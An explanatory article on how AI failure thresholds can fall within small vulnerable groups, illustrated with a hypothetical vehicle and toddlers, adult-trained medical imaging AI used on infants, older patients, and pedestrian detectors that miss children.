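# AI failure thresholds that fall within small, vulnerable groups

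## What it means for a failure threshold to fall inside a small group

Many artificial intelligence (AI) systems work well for most people but badly for people past some point on a scale, such as those below a certain height, under a certain age, or whose language has little written text to train on. The point at which the failure rate climbs steeply is a failure threshold. A threshold outside the range of people a system is used on harms nobody, and one in the middle of a large population shows up quickly in ordinary test results. A threshold inside a small group can do a lot of harm while barely changing the average score. The harm is worst when members of the group are fragile, as infants are when a hospital reads their chest X-rays with a system built for adults.

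A trait, in this context, is any measurable property of a person or a case, such as age, height, the size of a lesion on a scan or the amount of training text in a language. Plot the probability that a system succeeds against the trait and the result is a performance curve. Evaluators often fit an S-shaped logistic function to it:

success = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(x − b)))

Here x is the trait, b is the value at which the system succeeds half the time, and a sets the steepness. In *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026) describe the same formula from psychological testing theory, where it relates a test-taker's ability to a question's difficulty. As a grows, the curve approaches a step, with near-certain success on one side and near-certain failure on the other.

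Using one half as the marker is an old convention. Psychologists who study perception usually define a sensory threshold as the weakest stimulus that a person detects half the time, and *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) defines a language model's ability as the difficulty level at which its chance of success is 0.5. *Beyond Infraction Scores* (Bulat, Ardelean and Kirby, 2026) applies the convention to simulated driving. It varies one measured factor, such as the width of the gap between two parked cars, and calls the point where the fitted curve crosses one half the failure boundary. If the curve never crosses one half in the tested range, it reports no boundary. That rule would miss some serious thresholds. A vehicle that goes from failing once in a thousand encounters to once in five has become much worse, but it still succeeds 80% of the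 time. The failure threshold is therefore where failures rise steeply, and the failure boundary is one way of estimating it.

Many systems also have a different kind of cutoff, called the operating point. They compute a score and act only when it reaches that point. *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (Herlihy, Truong and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a hospital that refers patients to extra care once their predicted risk passes a set level. Developers choose operating points by trading missed cases against false alarms. *ArtifactBench* (2026), a benchmark for detectors of AI-generated music, uses a typical procedure. It keeps only the cutoffs with a false-positive rate of 5% or less, picks the one that catches the most true cases, and freezes it before testing.

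An operating point is a cutoff on the system's score, while a failure threshold is a point on the scale of a human trait, but an operating point can create a failure threshold. Suppose a pedestrian detector's score declines smoothly as pedestrians get shorter. Detections largely stop at the height where the typical score falls below the operating point. If the developer raises the operating point to reduce false alarms, that height rises too. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) repeats a warning from earlier research that apparent jumps in AI performance may partly come from pass-or-fail scoring. That warning is fair for benchmarks, but when the cutoff is part of the product, the jump is real, because a pedestrian whose score falls just short goes undetected.

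### A vehicle and 5,000 toddlers

All the numbers in this example are invented. An automated vehicle encounters pedestrians 1,000,000 times a year. A group's exposure is how often a system encounters its members in use, and the exposure of toddlers here is 5,000 encounters a year, or one in 200. The toddlers' heights follow a normal distribution with a mean of 90 cm and a standard deviation of 8 cm. A failure is an encounter that the vehicle handles wrongly, whether or not anyone gets hurt. The vehicle fails in 20% of its encounters with toddlers below a threshold height and in 0.1% of all other encounters.

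A threshold of 80 cm is 1.25 standard deviations below the mean, so 10.6% of toddlers, or about 528 encounters, fall under it. A 20% failure rate there gives about 106 failures. The other 4,472 toddler encounters add four or five more, for a total of about 110. Everyone else accounts for 995,000 × 0.001 = 995 failures, wherever the threshold lies.

| Threshold | Toddlers below it | Toddler failures | Failures among everyone else | Success with toddlers | Overall success |
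|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 cm | 10.6% | 110 | 995 | 97.8% | 99.89% |
| 90 cm | 50% | 502 | 995 | 90.0% | 99.85% |
| 100 cm | 89.4% | 895 | 995 | 82.1% | 99.81% |

Failures with toddlers increase eightfold from the top row to the bottom row, while overall success drops by 0.08 percentage points, which most people would read as noise. When the threshold is 100 cm, toddlers make up 0.5% of encounters and 47% of failures.

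The number of failures added by a small rise in the threshold depends on how many toddlers are near that height. Raising it by one centimeter affects only toddlers whose heights fall within that centimeter, and their chance of failure goes from 0.1% to 20%. A rise from 70 to 71 cm adds about 3 failures a year, because only about 13 of the 5,000 encounters involve toddlers in that range. A rise from 80 to 81 cm adds about 25, and one from 90 to 91 cm, where the bell curve peaks and the band holds about 249 encounters, adds 49. Above the mean, the number falls again, to about 21 between 100 and 101 cm and 2 between 110 and 111 cm. A software update that moved the threshold by a centimeter could therefore be trivial or serious for toddlers, but even in the worst case it would change the overall success rate by only 0.005 percentage points.

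### How a group average can hide a threshold

An average misleads most simply when a large group outweighs a small one. *Designing Disaggregated Evaluations of AI Systems* (Barocas, Guo and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a test set with 90 items from group A and 10 from group B. A system that gets every A right and every B wrong scores 90%. The paper's remedy is disaggregated evaluation, which measures and reports performance separately for each group. Herlihy and colleagues describe the standard method, which is to split the test data by group and compute the same metric, such as accuracy, on each part. For the vehicle with a 90 cm threshold, this would show 90% for toddlers and 99.9% for everyone else, making the gap easy to see.

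But the toddler figure is itself an average. Three quite different vehicles would produce it:

| Pattern | Failure rate at 85 cm | Failure rate at 95 cm | Average over all toddlers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharp drop in success below 90 cm | 20% | 0.1% | 10.05% |
| Gradual decline, 0.4 points per centimeter | 12.05% | 8.05% | 10.05% |
| Uniform gap between toddlers and others | 10.05% | 10.05% | 10.05% |

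With the sharp drop, half of the toddlers face 200 times the risk of the other half, and an engineer should look for a cause that depends on height, perhaps the angle of a camera. The risk doesn't depend on height in the case of the uniform gap, and the cause might be the way toddlers move. A single failure rate for all toddlers can't distinguish these cases, so the evaluator has to compare failure rates across heights.

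*Modeling Failure Dynamics in Time-Constrained Authentication Systems* (2026), a study of logins on text-menu phone services, offers a formal test of whether a drop is sharp. It defines a "success cliff" as the first level of difficulty at which success falls by at least a set amount and that fall exceeds the previous level's by at least a second set amount. As the toddlers' height decreases one centimeter at a time, the sharp pattern loses nothing, then 19.9 points in one step, so it easily passes the test. The gradual pattern fails because it loses 0.4 points at every step, and the drop never grows. The analyst chooses both minimums, so sharpness is partly a matter of convention.

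*Are Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) offers a measure that needs no such minimums. It separates the position of a boundary from its width, the distance between the points of 25% and 75% success. The paper's own axis is a ranking of AI models, but the idea transfers to human traits, where it suggests a natural yardstick: a drop is sharp for a group if its width is small next to the spread of the trait within that group. For the logistic curve the width is about 2.2 divided by a. A drop 1 cm wide cuts through a group of toddlers whose heights have a standard deviation of 8 cm. A drop 40 cm wide treats most of them much alike. (A curve like the vehicle's, which levels off at 80% success, would need different cut points.)

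Many traits produce no threshold. Mertens and colleagues asked experienced workers to judge AI output on thousands of workplace tasks, and found that a tenfold increase in the time a task takes a human lowered the predicted rate of acceptable answers by only about 6.6 percentage points. When the curve is that flat, improving the system helps a little everywhere, whereas on a steep curve it mainly helps the cases near the drop.

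Group averages can also mislead in the other direction, by suggesting that a system treats two groups differently when it does not. If the vehicle with the 90 cm threshold is used in a second town, where toddlers average 94 cm with the same spread, its failure rate with toddlers falls from 10.05% to 6.2%, though a child of any given height runs the same risk in both towns. *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (Pfohl, Harris and colleagues, 2025) shows that when traits relate to outcomes in the same way in every group but some groups have more of a trait than others, even the best possible predictive model will generally show unequal averages. Comparing people with the same traits removes the difference. The extra failures in the first town are still real, but the engineer should work on the performance curve rather than look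 for something peculiar to the town.

All of this assumes that someone recorded the trait that defines the group. *Subgroup Performance Analysis in Hidden Stratifications* (2025) says the standard practice in medical imaging is to split results by whatever traits the data already contain, such as age and sex. An earlier paper, *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (2019), named the problem of unlabeled subsets hidden stratification and reported performance differences of up to 20% on clinically important subsets. Labels may not be enough either. In a test set of 5,000 diabetes patients, Herlihy and colleagues count 620 women over 80, only six of whom are Hispanic. Evaluators tend to drop groups that small or merge them into a category like "other". Merging the toddlers with all pedestrians under 18 would similarly hide much of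 the gap in their results.

### Three senses of vulnerability

People call a group vulnerable for different reasons, which don't always occur together. A system may fail the group's members more often, a failure may harm them more, or they may be less able to notice a failure and avoid or recover from the damage.

Definitions of vulnerability differ on whether it includes a lack of capacity to cope. *Introduction to WGII AR6 Fact Sheets*, from the IPCC, the UN climate panel, includes both that and susceptibility to harm. *Vulnerability* (2017), a terminology entry from UNDRR, the UN office for disaster risk, mentions only susceptibility and has a separate entry for coping capacity. Neither definition includes how often the hazard occurs. An assessment of an AI system has to account for that frequency somewhere, because the system itself is the hazard and may affect some people far more often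 than others.

Car engineers already rate severity, controllability and exposure separately. Brewer, Becker and colleagues (2018), in *Functional Safety Assessment of a Generic Automated Lane Centering System*, describe the scheme in ISO 26262, an international safety standard for the electronics in road vehicles. Severity is the extent of the harm to the people involved, from no injuries to fatal ones. Controllability is the ability of those people, including bystanders as well as the driver, to avoid the harm by reacting in time. Exposure refers to being in a situation where a fault would be dangerous, which is close to the count of encounters in the toddler example. For a fault with the highest severity and the highest exposure, the required safety level rises from B to D, the strictest, as the situation goes from simply controllable to uncontrollable. At very low exposure, however, the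 same uncontrollable and possibly fatal fault gets only an A. Any scheme of this kind therefore puts a small group at a disadvantage if an analyst treats the group's encounters as a separate, rare situation.

*Safe for Whom?* (2025) has evaluators rate the severity of the potential harm from a chatbot's advice separately from the likelihood that a particular user will suffer it. Advice to take on a large debt rates as almost certain to harm a person with no income, while someone with savings could get the same advice and lose little.

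The toddlers in the example are vulnerable in the first sense by assumption, since the vehicle fails far more often with the shorter ones. They may well be vulnerable in the other two senses. A two-year-old may be less likely than an adult to step back from a car that isn't slowing down. The failure counts omit these differences and treat the threshold as exactly known, so an estimate of harm needs to weight failures by severity and account for uncertainty about the threshold. The weights can change which group bears most of the harm. With the threshold at 90 cm, toddlers suffer about a third of all failures, so they bear most of the harm only if the average failure hurts a toddler at least twice as much as it hurts anyone else.

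## Adult medical AI used on infants and on the oldest patients

The toddler example assumes that the vehicle has a failure threshold. Medical imaging provides measured cases, because companies build most imaging software for adults while hospitals also treat babies.

In an early study, *Diagnostic performance of artificial intelligence approved for adults* (2022), Shin, Son and colleagues ran a commercial program, Lunit INSIGHT CXR, on 2,273 chest X-rays of patients aged 18 or under at a South Korean hospital. The program was intended for patients aged 19 or older. It was designed to detect eight kinds of abnormality, including pneumothorax (air trapped between the lung and the chest wall), consolidation (lung tissue filled with fluid or pus, as in pneumonia) and cardiomegaly (an enlarged heart). The researchers treated one pediatric radiologist's readings as the correct answers.

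The program classified 87.5% of the X-rays correctly. Excluding its findings on heart size raised accuracy to 89.5%. Also excluding children aged two or under raised it to 96.9%, close to the 97–99% that the manufacturer reports for adults.

The paper gives no error rate for the youngest children, but one can be calculated from its counts. Excluding heart size, the program made 238 errors, 194 of them in children aged two or under. Older children accounted for 1,514 of the X-rays, which leaves 759 for the younger ones. The error rate was therefore about 26% (194 of 759) at age two or under and about 3% (44 of 1,514) above that age.

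The published percentages also reveal what kinds of error these were. Sensitivity is the share of abnormal X-rays that a system catches, and specificity is the share of normal ones that it correctly leaves alone. Working back from both gives the following counts:

| | Aged 2 or under | Over 2 |
|---|---|---|
| X-rays | 759 | 1,514 |
| Abnormal X-rays | 215 (28%) | 132 (9%) |
| Abnormal X-rays missed or given the wrong finding | 102 (47%) | 18 (14%) |
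| Normal X-rays flagged | 89 (16%) | 29 (2%) |
| All errors | 191 (25%) | 47 (3%) |

(The totals differ by three from the paper's age breakdown.) The program got nearly half of the youngest children's abnormal X-rays wrong. Their overall error rate was higher than the older children's partly because they were ill more often, and the program does worse on abnormal X-rays at any age. But if only 9% of their X-rays had been abnormal, as among the older children, their error rate would still have been about 19%, so most of the gap would remain.

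Children aged two or under made up a third of this sample, so the problem was visible in the average. In a general hospital they might account for 1% of chest X-rays. If the program read 98% of the other X-rays correctly, a 26% error rate in the youngest would lower overall accuracy only to 97.8%, though these children would account for about 11% of all errors.

### How sharply performance changes with age

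Of the 238 errors, 109 involved babies under one, 49 one-year-olds, 36 two-year-olds and only 6 three-year-olds. The remaining 38 were spread over ages 4 to 18. The paper doesn't report how many children of each age had X-rays, so the drop from 15.1% of all errors at age two to 2.5% at age three may not mean that the error rate falls sharply at the third birthday. Shin and colleagues also fitted a regression in which the odds of an error fall by about 18% with each year of age, but the regression fits a smooth change, so it can't show a sudden drop.

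A later study from the same hospital helps fill the gap. In *Optimizing adult-oriented artificial intelligence for pediatric chest radiographs by adjusting operating points*, Shin, Han and colleagues (2024) tested the same product on X-rays from an overlapping period. Their main set of 4,727 X-rays included 766 from babies under one, 1,093 from children aged one or two, and 1,634 from children aged 3 to 11. The table below applies those proportions to the 2022 sample and assumes that X-rays were spread evenly across each year of age within a bracket.

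| Age | Errors | Estimated X-rays | Estimated error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 | 109 | 313 | 35% |
| 1 | 49 | 223 | 22% |
| 2 | 36 | 223 | 16% |
| 3 | 6 | 96 | 6% |
| 4 to 18 | 38 | 1,418 | 3% |

On these rough estimates, the error rate more than halves between infancy and age two, then more than halves again by age three. But the rate at age three is based on only six errors, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 2% to 14%. The data fit a sudden drop near the third birthday about as well as a steep decline that levels off around age four. Either would be a sharp change for a hospital whose patients range from newborns to people in their nineties. With a steep decline, though, a newborn and a two-year-old would face quite different risks.

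*Deep learning for pediatric chest x-ray diagnosis* (Agarwal, Rau and colleagues, 2025) tested the same product line on 958 children aged 2 to 14 at a German hospital. Accuracy was 78% at ages 2 to 6 and 89.7% at ages 7 to 14. The difference came from more false alarms in the younger group, where specificity was 74%, compared with 90.3% in the older group. Sensitivity was about the same, at 88.1% and 86.2%. The researchers split the sample at age seven partly to get two groups of similar size, so the result doesn't show that a threshold lies there.

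The German results make a single jump in accuracy at age three less likely. If children aged three to six did as well as the older group, two-year-olds would have to account for all the extra errors. Even if they made up 30% of the younger group, the program would have to get half of them wrong, compared with the 16% estimated from the Korean data. A gradual improvement that continues into the school years fits the German results better.

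However, the two studies determined the correct answers differently. In the Korean study, the radiologist saw the program's output before accepting or rejecting it, which may have biased the answers toward the program's. In the German study, a radiologist read the X-rays in a separate session. Agarwal and colleagues cite this difference as a reason to be cautious about the higher Korean accuracy. Their own figures also include errors about heart size, which the Korean age breakdown leaves out.

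### Why an adult system fails on infants

Some of the errors occur when the program mistakes normal anatomy for disease. The thymus, an immune gland behind the breastbone, is large in infancy and shrinks later. Shin and colleagues show the X-ray of a healthy four-month-old girl whose thymus the program marked as both a consolidation and a nodule, with an abnormality score of 88 out of 100.

Heart proportions cause a similar problem. Radiologists compare heart width with chest width, and the normal ratio is below 50% in adults but can reach 60% in newborns. A three-month-old boy with a ratio of 50%, normal for his age, got a cardiomegaly score of 56. Across the 2022 sample, fewer than one in eight of the program's cardiomegaly flags were correct.

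A third cause is the operating point, the score above which the program reports a finding. The manufacturer set it at 15 for adults. Agarwal and colleagues found that 44.5 gave the highest sum of sensitivity and specificity in their sample. At that setting, false alarms fell from 134 to about 58 among 758 children with no relevant finding, while misses rose from 25 to 40 among 200 children with one. They chose and tested the setting on the same children, so the gain could be smaller elsewhere. The higher setting would not have helped the two Korean infants, whose scores of 88 and 56 exceed it. When a program gives a normal organ a high score, further training on children's images is more likely to help than raising the operating point.

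The adult cutoff score of 15 was too high for detecting pneumothorax in the youngest children. In the 2024 study, the program caught 96.7% of cases in patients over two but only 50% in those aged two or under. It still ranked the X-rays well in both groups, with an AUROC of 0.997 in the older group and 0.978 in the younger one. The AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen case with the condition scores higher than one without it, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The young children with pneumothorax mostly scored higher than those without it, but half of them scored below the cutoff. Much of this failure threshold therefore comes from where the cutoff was set.

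Shin and colleagues found that a setting of 3 caught every pneumothorax in these young children but also flagged 5.7% of unaffected X-rays, up from 0.2%. On a second set of X-rays, the same change raised sensitivity only from 40% to 60%. Judging by the percentages, the first set had about eight affected X-rays and the second about five, far too few for a reliable estimate.

The 2022 study reported a sensitivity of 98.5% for pneumothorax across all ages and suggested that such software could screen for critical cases. But the hospital's pneumothorax patients were mostly teenagers, with an average age of 15.7 in the main 2024 set, so an overall figure is almost no evidence of how well the software detects the condition in babies.

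The program's misses in the youngest children may come from how the X-rays were taken rather than from age. In the same set, it missed about 4 of 8 pneumothoraxes in this group, 4 of 20 on X-rays from portable machines, and 4 of 21 on X-rays taken from front to back. These could be the same four images, since staff often X-ray babies in bed with a portable machine. The study splits the results by one trait at a time, so it can't separate the effect of a small chest from the effect of the machine.

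### Other scans, other thresholds

Laborie, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of adult-trained artificial intelligence models in paediatric imaging*, reviewed 20 studies that applied adult-trained AI to children without adapting it. They report that performance dropped in 18 of the studies and was worst for children under about two years old.

One of the clearest age patterns in the review comes from a 2015 program that outlines the lungs on X-rays. Its score, which measures how much its outline overlaps with an expert's (100% is a perfect match), was 95.4% in adults, 93.8% at ages 11 to 17, 83.2% at ages 2 to 10, and 36.8% in children under two. A model trained on adults to outline organs on CT scans, which combine many X-rays into cross-sections, showed a similar drop. It scored 80–92% in adults, depending on the organ, and 7–65% in children aged two or under.

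The evidence is narrower than twenty studies would suggest, because several reuse the same patients, including the two Korean studies. Laborie and colleagues count 16 separate datasets, but their descriptions suggest that even this is too high. Two pneumonia studies appear to use the same set of 5,856 X-rays from Guangzhou, two lung-outline studies draw on a collection of 161 X-rays, and two organ-outline studies share 359 public CT scans. The five papers the review cites for its main statement about the youngest children seem to rest on only three main collections. The finding is plausible, since the anatomy explains it, but it needs more independent tests.

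Age apparently made no difference to a program that outlines organs in the head and neck. It did equally well in children and adults lying in standard positions, and failed in both when patients lay face down or rotated. A tool that classifies thyroid nodules did about as well in children as in adults, but its young patients were 15.5 years old on average, so the result is little evidence that it works in infants. In one study, software for finding spinal fractures caught only 18% of fractures in patients aged 5 to 15, compared with up to 94% in adults. The age at which an adult system becomes dependable evidently varies with the task, so a rule such as "safe above two" can't be carried over from one product to another.

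AI may miss more lung nodules in children because the nodules are smaller, rather than because of the patients' age itself. In one study in the review, a deep-learning detector found 95.5% of nodules in adults and 53.1% in children, while an older kind of detector found 83.9% and 68.4%. The children were 13 on average, well past the age when the thymus is large. Their nodules had a mean diameter of 5.4 mm, compared with 11.0 mm in the adults, and the researchers attributed the gap in detection to this difference. In another study, of patients aged 12 to 18, a commercial detector found 39% of all nodules on thin-slice scans and 68% of those that met the software's stated minimum size.

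Nodule size alone could produce such a gap, just as differences in toddlers' heights alone made the vehicle's failure rates differ between two towns. The detector might be equally likely to find identical nodules in a child and an adult. If it fails below a certain nodule size, barring its use on children would not protect adults with small nodules, and training it on more children's chest scans might do little unless those scans contained small nodules. To tell whether age or size is the cause, an evaluator has to compare children and adults with nodules of the same size. The commercial detector's results suggest that size explains much of the problem but perhaps not all of it, because 68% is still at the bottom of the range reported for adults.

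Few companies have published the data for such a comparison. Laborie and colleagues cite a survey of 149 AI medical devices labeled for use in children in 2024. Developers had validated 28 of them on data that included children and 22 on adults alone, and there was no information about the other 99. Another survey, of 213 AI devices for radiology, found only four with clear labeling about suitability for children.

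### The oldest patients

Age also affects AI performance in older patients, but the recent evidence shows mostly gradual declines and no failures like those in infants. Some systems do better in older patients than in younger ones.

The largest of these AI studies, *Transportability of an artificial intelligence electrocardiography model for structural heart disease* (Otabor, Hassan and colleagues, 2026), tested a model called EchoNext-Mini on 45,878 American patients. The model uses an electrocardiogram (ECG), a recording of the heart's electrical activity, to look for structural heart disease, such as faulty valves or a weak heart muscle. Its AUROC was 0.773 for patients under 65, 0.751 for those aged 65 to 79, and 0.732 for the 11,026 aged 80 or older. Its risk estimates also became more overconfident as patients' age increased.

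The AUROC for all patients together was 0.790, higher than in any of the three age groups. This can happen because heart disease is much more common in old age and the model takes age as an input. The pooled AUROC includes many easy comparisons, such as ranking a sick 85-year-old above a healthy 40-year-old. Within one age group, the model has to distinguish between people who are more alike, which is harder and is often the task a doctor faces. An overall AUROC can therefore overstate performance in every age group.

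*Multimodal Transformer–Based Electrocardiogram Analysis for Cardiovascular Comorbidity Detection* (2026) reports a similar decline with age for another ECG model. The model's AUROC falls from 0.872 in patients aged 54 or under to 0.847 and 0.834 in the next two age groups and 0.811 in those over 78. *Automated Detection of Reduced Ejection Fraction Using an ECG-Enabled Digital Stethoscope* (2025) tested an AI stethoscope that detects weak pumping of the heart. The stethoscope's specificity was 70.7% in patients over 70, compared with 78.3% overall, so older patients without the condition got false alarms more often.

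Other systems show little or no decline in older patients. An AI tool that assesses blood flow to the heart from CT scans had an AUROC of 0.85 in older patients and 0.87 in younger ones, according to *Diagnostic Performance of a Novel AI–Guided Coronary Computed Tomography Algorithm*. *External assessment of an artificial intelligence-enabled electrocardiogram for aortic stenosis detection* (2025) tested a model for finding a narrowed heart valve and found that both sensitivity and specificity rose with age. *Computer-aided diagnosis system for thoracic computed tomography of rib fractures* (2026), a preliminary study, found that radiologists working alone raised more false alarms in older patients, and that AI assistance brought the number down to the level of the younger group.

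*Simulating mismatch between calibration and target population in AI for mammography* (2025) reports that three breast-screening systems also did better in women over 70 than in women in their forties. When the researchers set the operating point using only women aged 40 to 49 and then applied it to the full range of ages, false-positive rates rose by 130% to 232%, depending on the system.

Most of these studies use wide age bands, which could hide a sharp drop in performance among the oldest patients. A group labeled "80 and older" consists largely of people in their eighties. In *Early Warning Scores in Emergency Department Patients Aged 80 Years or Older*, Covino, Cacciamani Fanelli and colleagues (2026) came closer to a true performance curve by using overlapping five-year age windows for 50,645 emergency patients in Rome. They tested five early warning scores, which are not AI but simple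 point systems based largely on vital signs such as pulse and blood pressure. Four became worse at predicting death or intensive care within a day as age increased, with the steepest decline after 90. The fifth improved with age and outperformed the others above 94.

In the oldest patients, too, age may be a proxy for other traits. *Artificial intelligence in spinal fracture imaging* (2026), a review, attributes the difficulty of reading images of older spines to worn joints, earlier fractures and bone loss, which vary widely among people of the same age. For early warning scores, the relevant trait may be frailty, the loss of physical reserve that makes a minor illness dangerous. *One Score Fits All?* (2026) argues that frailty captures risks that vital signs miss, such as poor mobility and cognitive decline, and that frail patients can deteriorate without alarming readings.

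*Impact of frailty on the performance of the National Early Warning Score* (2023), a small study of hospital patients with COVID-19, tested a widely used warning score in frail and non-frail patients. At its usual cutoff, the score identified 18 of the 21 non-frail patients who later died (86%) and 11 of the 18 frail patients who did (61%). The margins of error overlap, so the true gap could be much smaller or larger. If the gap is real, such a score may be safer for a fit 90-year-old than for a frail 70-year-old, and results split only by age would combine fit and frail patients in each group.

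## Driving systems and small children

Hospitals can avoid using an adult X-ray program on infants, but a car with automated driving or automatic braking has to work around everyone on the street, including children. To avoid hitting a child, the system has to detect the child, predict where the child will go, and brake or steer in time. A failure at any step can end in a collision, but the remedies differ. Adding pictures of children to the training data may help a detector that overlooks them, but it won't help a system that detects a child and still fails to brake or steer.

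### How a small body reduces the time to react

A pedestrian's height in a camera image is proportional to their actual height and inversely proportional to their distance. A 90 cm toddler at 20 meters fills as many rows of pixels as a 180 cm adult at 40 meters. If a detector needs a certain number of rows to recognize a person, it recognizes the toddler at only half the distance at which it recognizes the adult. At 50 km/h, losing 20 meters leaves 1.4 seconds less to react.

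Whether the loss matters depends on the car's speed. Take an imaginary detector that recognizes a 180 cm adult from 40 meters away, so that its range is 40/1.8, or about 22, times a person's height. The car needs enough range to cover its reaction time and its braking distance, which gives a minimum height:

minimum height = 0.045 × (vt + v²/2a)

Here v is the car's speed, t is the delay before braking starts, and a is the deceleration. With a half-second delay and hard braking at 8 m/s², the minimum height of a person the car can stop for is 38 cm at 30 km/h, 86 cm at 50 km/h and 116 cm at 60 km/h. At 30 km/h, the car can therefore stop for anyone who can stand. With the same detector, the failure threshold is within the range of toddlers' heights at 50 km/h and above nearly all of them at 60 km/h.

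Obstacles also hide more of a short person. A hedge 60 cm high covers the bottom third of a 180 cm adult and two thirds of a 90 cm toddler, and a parked car can hide a toddler completely. An adult's head is often visible over the hood or through the windows before the adult steps into the road.

The US standard for automatic emergency braking includes a test of this situation, set out in eCFR's *Standard No. 127; Automatic emergency braking systems for light vehicles*. A child dummy walks at 5 km/h from behind two parked cars into the path of an approaching one. At the closest spacing the standard allows, the side of the parked cars is 2.2 meters from the line that the middle of the moving car follows. The dummy takes about 1.6 seconds to cover that distance. If d is the distance and u the child's speed, the time left to detect the child and apply the brakes is roughly:

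time left = d/u − v/2a

| Speed of the car | Child walking at 5 km/h | Child running at 8 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| 30 km/h | 1.1 seconds | 0.5 seconds |
| 40 km/h | 0.9 seconds | 0.3 seconds |
| 50 km/h | 0.7 seconds | 0.1 seconds |

A tenth of a second is too short for almost any system, however good its detector. A car that slows from 50 to 30 km/h beside a row of parked cars gains about a third of a second, and would hit a child less hard if it failed to stop. A car that doesn't slow down there is driving unsafely, even if it detects every child the moment one appears.

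### Pedestrian detectors and children

The best-known measurements cover only detection. In *Bias Behind the Wheel*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2023) ran eight research detectors on 8,311 street images from four public collections. They had people label 20,115 of the pedestrians as adults or children. On average, the detectors missed 43.89% of the children and 23.75% of the adults. The difference is 20.14 percentage points, which the paper reports as "20.14% higher". In relative terms, the detectors missed children 85% more often.

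The average conceals large differences between detectors:

| Detector | Adults missed | Children missed | Gap in points | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cascade RCNN | 5.1% | 26.6% | 21.4 | 5.2 |
| Faster RCNN | 5.2% | 26.1% | 20.8 | 5.0 |
| YOLOX | 12.6% | 42.5% | 29.8 | 3.4 |
| RetinaNet | 14.4% | 44.3% | 30.0 | 3.1 |
| MGAN | 33.6% | 46.5% | 13.0 | 1.4 |
| ALFNet | 36.6% | 53.5% | 16.9 | 1.5 |
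| CSP | 37.7% | 50.4% | 12.7 | 1.3 |
| PRNet | 44.7% | 61.3% | 16.6 | 1.4 |

The two detectors that were best with adults were also the best with children, but they had the largest relative gap between the groups, missing children about five times as often as adults. A buyer who looked only at overall figures would barely notice this gap, because children made up only 591 of the 20,115 labels (2.9%). Faster RCNN's overall miss rate works out at 5.9%, 0.6 points above its rate for adults, even though children account for 13% of its misses.

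This is good evidence that detectors of that generation had more trouble with children than with adults, since the gap was statistically significant in 30 of the 32 combinations of detector and image collection. It is much weaker evidence about where a threshold lies, because "child" covers everyone from toddlers to near-teenagers, the labelers judged age by appearance, and nobody recorded height. Faster RCNN's 26% miss rate could mean that it misses every kind of child equally often, or that it misses half of the children at the adult rate and the other half, perhaps the smallest, 47% of the time.

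Li and colleagues suggest that children are harder to detect because they look smaller in the image. They show that children and undetected pedestrians both tend to occupy small areas of the image, but they don't compare children with adults of the same height in pixels. That comparison would separate size from other causes, as it would for the lung nodules in children's scans. If size is the only cause, a child becomes as detectable as an adult once the car is close enough, and the danger is late detection. If the detectors have also learned adult proportions or movements, some children might go unrecognized even at close range.

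The choice of images probably makes the gap look smaller than it would be at equal distances. The researchers kept only pedestrians who were mostly unobstructed and at least 50 pixels tall. If a 180 cm adult is 50 pixels tall at 72 meters, a 90 cm toddler is that tall at 36 meters, so the test would include adults up to 72 meters away but toddlers only up to 36.

The average share of children missed rose from 41% by day to 63% at night, and the share of adults rose from 19% to 38%. The night figures for children are rough because, judging by the percentages, they rest on only 71 labels. For Faster RCNN, the rise from 25% to 34% could easily be due to chance.

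How far any of this applies to cars on sale is uncertain. In King's College London's *Driverless cars worse at detecting children and darker-skinned pedestrians say scientists* (2023), Jie Zhang, one of the researchers, argued that carmakers don't disclose their detection software but usually build on the same open-source systems, and so are likely to have the same problem. That is a reasonable suspicion and not a measurement. Commercial developers train on their own data, and many add radar or lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses. (The same press release gave a gap of just over 7.5% between light-skinned and dark-skinned pedestrians. The paper now puts it at 0.44 points, which is not statistically significant, while the age gap is still about 20.)

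A car gets many chances to detect the same person. If a detector missed a child in 44% of images and each miss were independent, the chance of missing the child in ten consecutive images would be about 0.03%. Real misses aren't independent, because the child's size, clothing and surroundings hardly change from one frame to the next. The chance of missing the child throughout an encounter must therefore lie between 0.03% and 44%, which is too wide a range to say how often a car would fail to brake.

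### Side views and hidden legs

*Beyond Overall Accuracy* (Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues, 2025) later examined posture in a much larger sample, testing eight detectors, including versions of the newer YOLOv12, on 194,909 pedestrians in images from 31 European cities. The detectors more often missed people who stood with their legs together, kept their elbows straight, or appeared from the side. The side-view weakness is more worrying than its size alone would suggest, because people crossing the road usually appear from the side.

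Hiding the lower body raised the miss rate more than hiding the head did. With ALFNet at a confidence cutoff of 0.5, the miss rate was about 22 percentage points higher for people whose left hip was hidden, but only about 4 points higher for those whose left eye was. Some of that difference may arise because an obstacle that hides the hip usually hides the legs too. The study doesn't report results for children, but a parked car or low wall can hide a toddler's hips while leaving an adult's visible. The finding therefore gives a second reason, apart from image size, to expect trouble detecting small children.

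The study also found that miss rates rose sharply with the confidence score required to count a detection. ALFNet missed 7% of pedestrians with no cutoff, 34% with a cutoff of 0.25 and 61% with a cutoff of 0.75. For Cascade R-CNN the figures were 1.2%, 5.6% and 10.8%. A carmaker can't remove the cutoff, because the car would then brake for shadows and signposts, and cars behind might run into it. The US standard also prohibits sharp automatic braking when a car drives over a steel plate or between two parked cars. If small children tend to get lower confidence scores than adults, as their higher miss rates suggest, a cutoff chosen to avoid false alarms would discard correct detections of children more often than those of adults.

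### The Cruise cars

In 2023 The Intercept, a US news site, obtained internal safety documents from Cruise, General Motors' self-driving division. According to *Cruise Kept Driverless Cars on the Road Despite Issues Detecting Children*, The Daily Beast's summary of The Intercept's report, Cruise knew its cars had problems detecting children and kept the cars on the street. In one test drive, a car detected a toddler-sized dummy and still struck it at 28 mph (45 km/h).

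The Intercept reported on documents that included assessments warning that Cruise's self-driving cars might not take extra care around children. It also reported that Cruise ran fewer cars in the daytime, when more children are about. Cruise denied that its cars failed to detect children or to take proper care around them.

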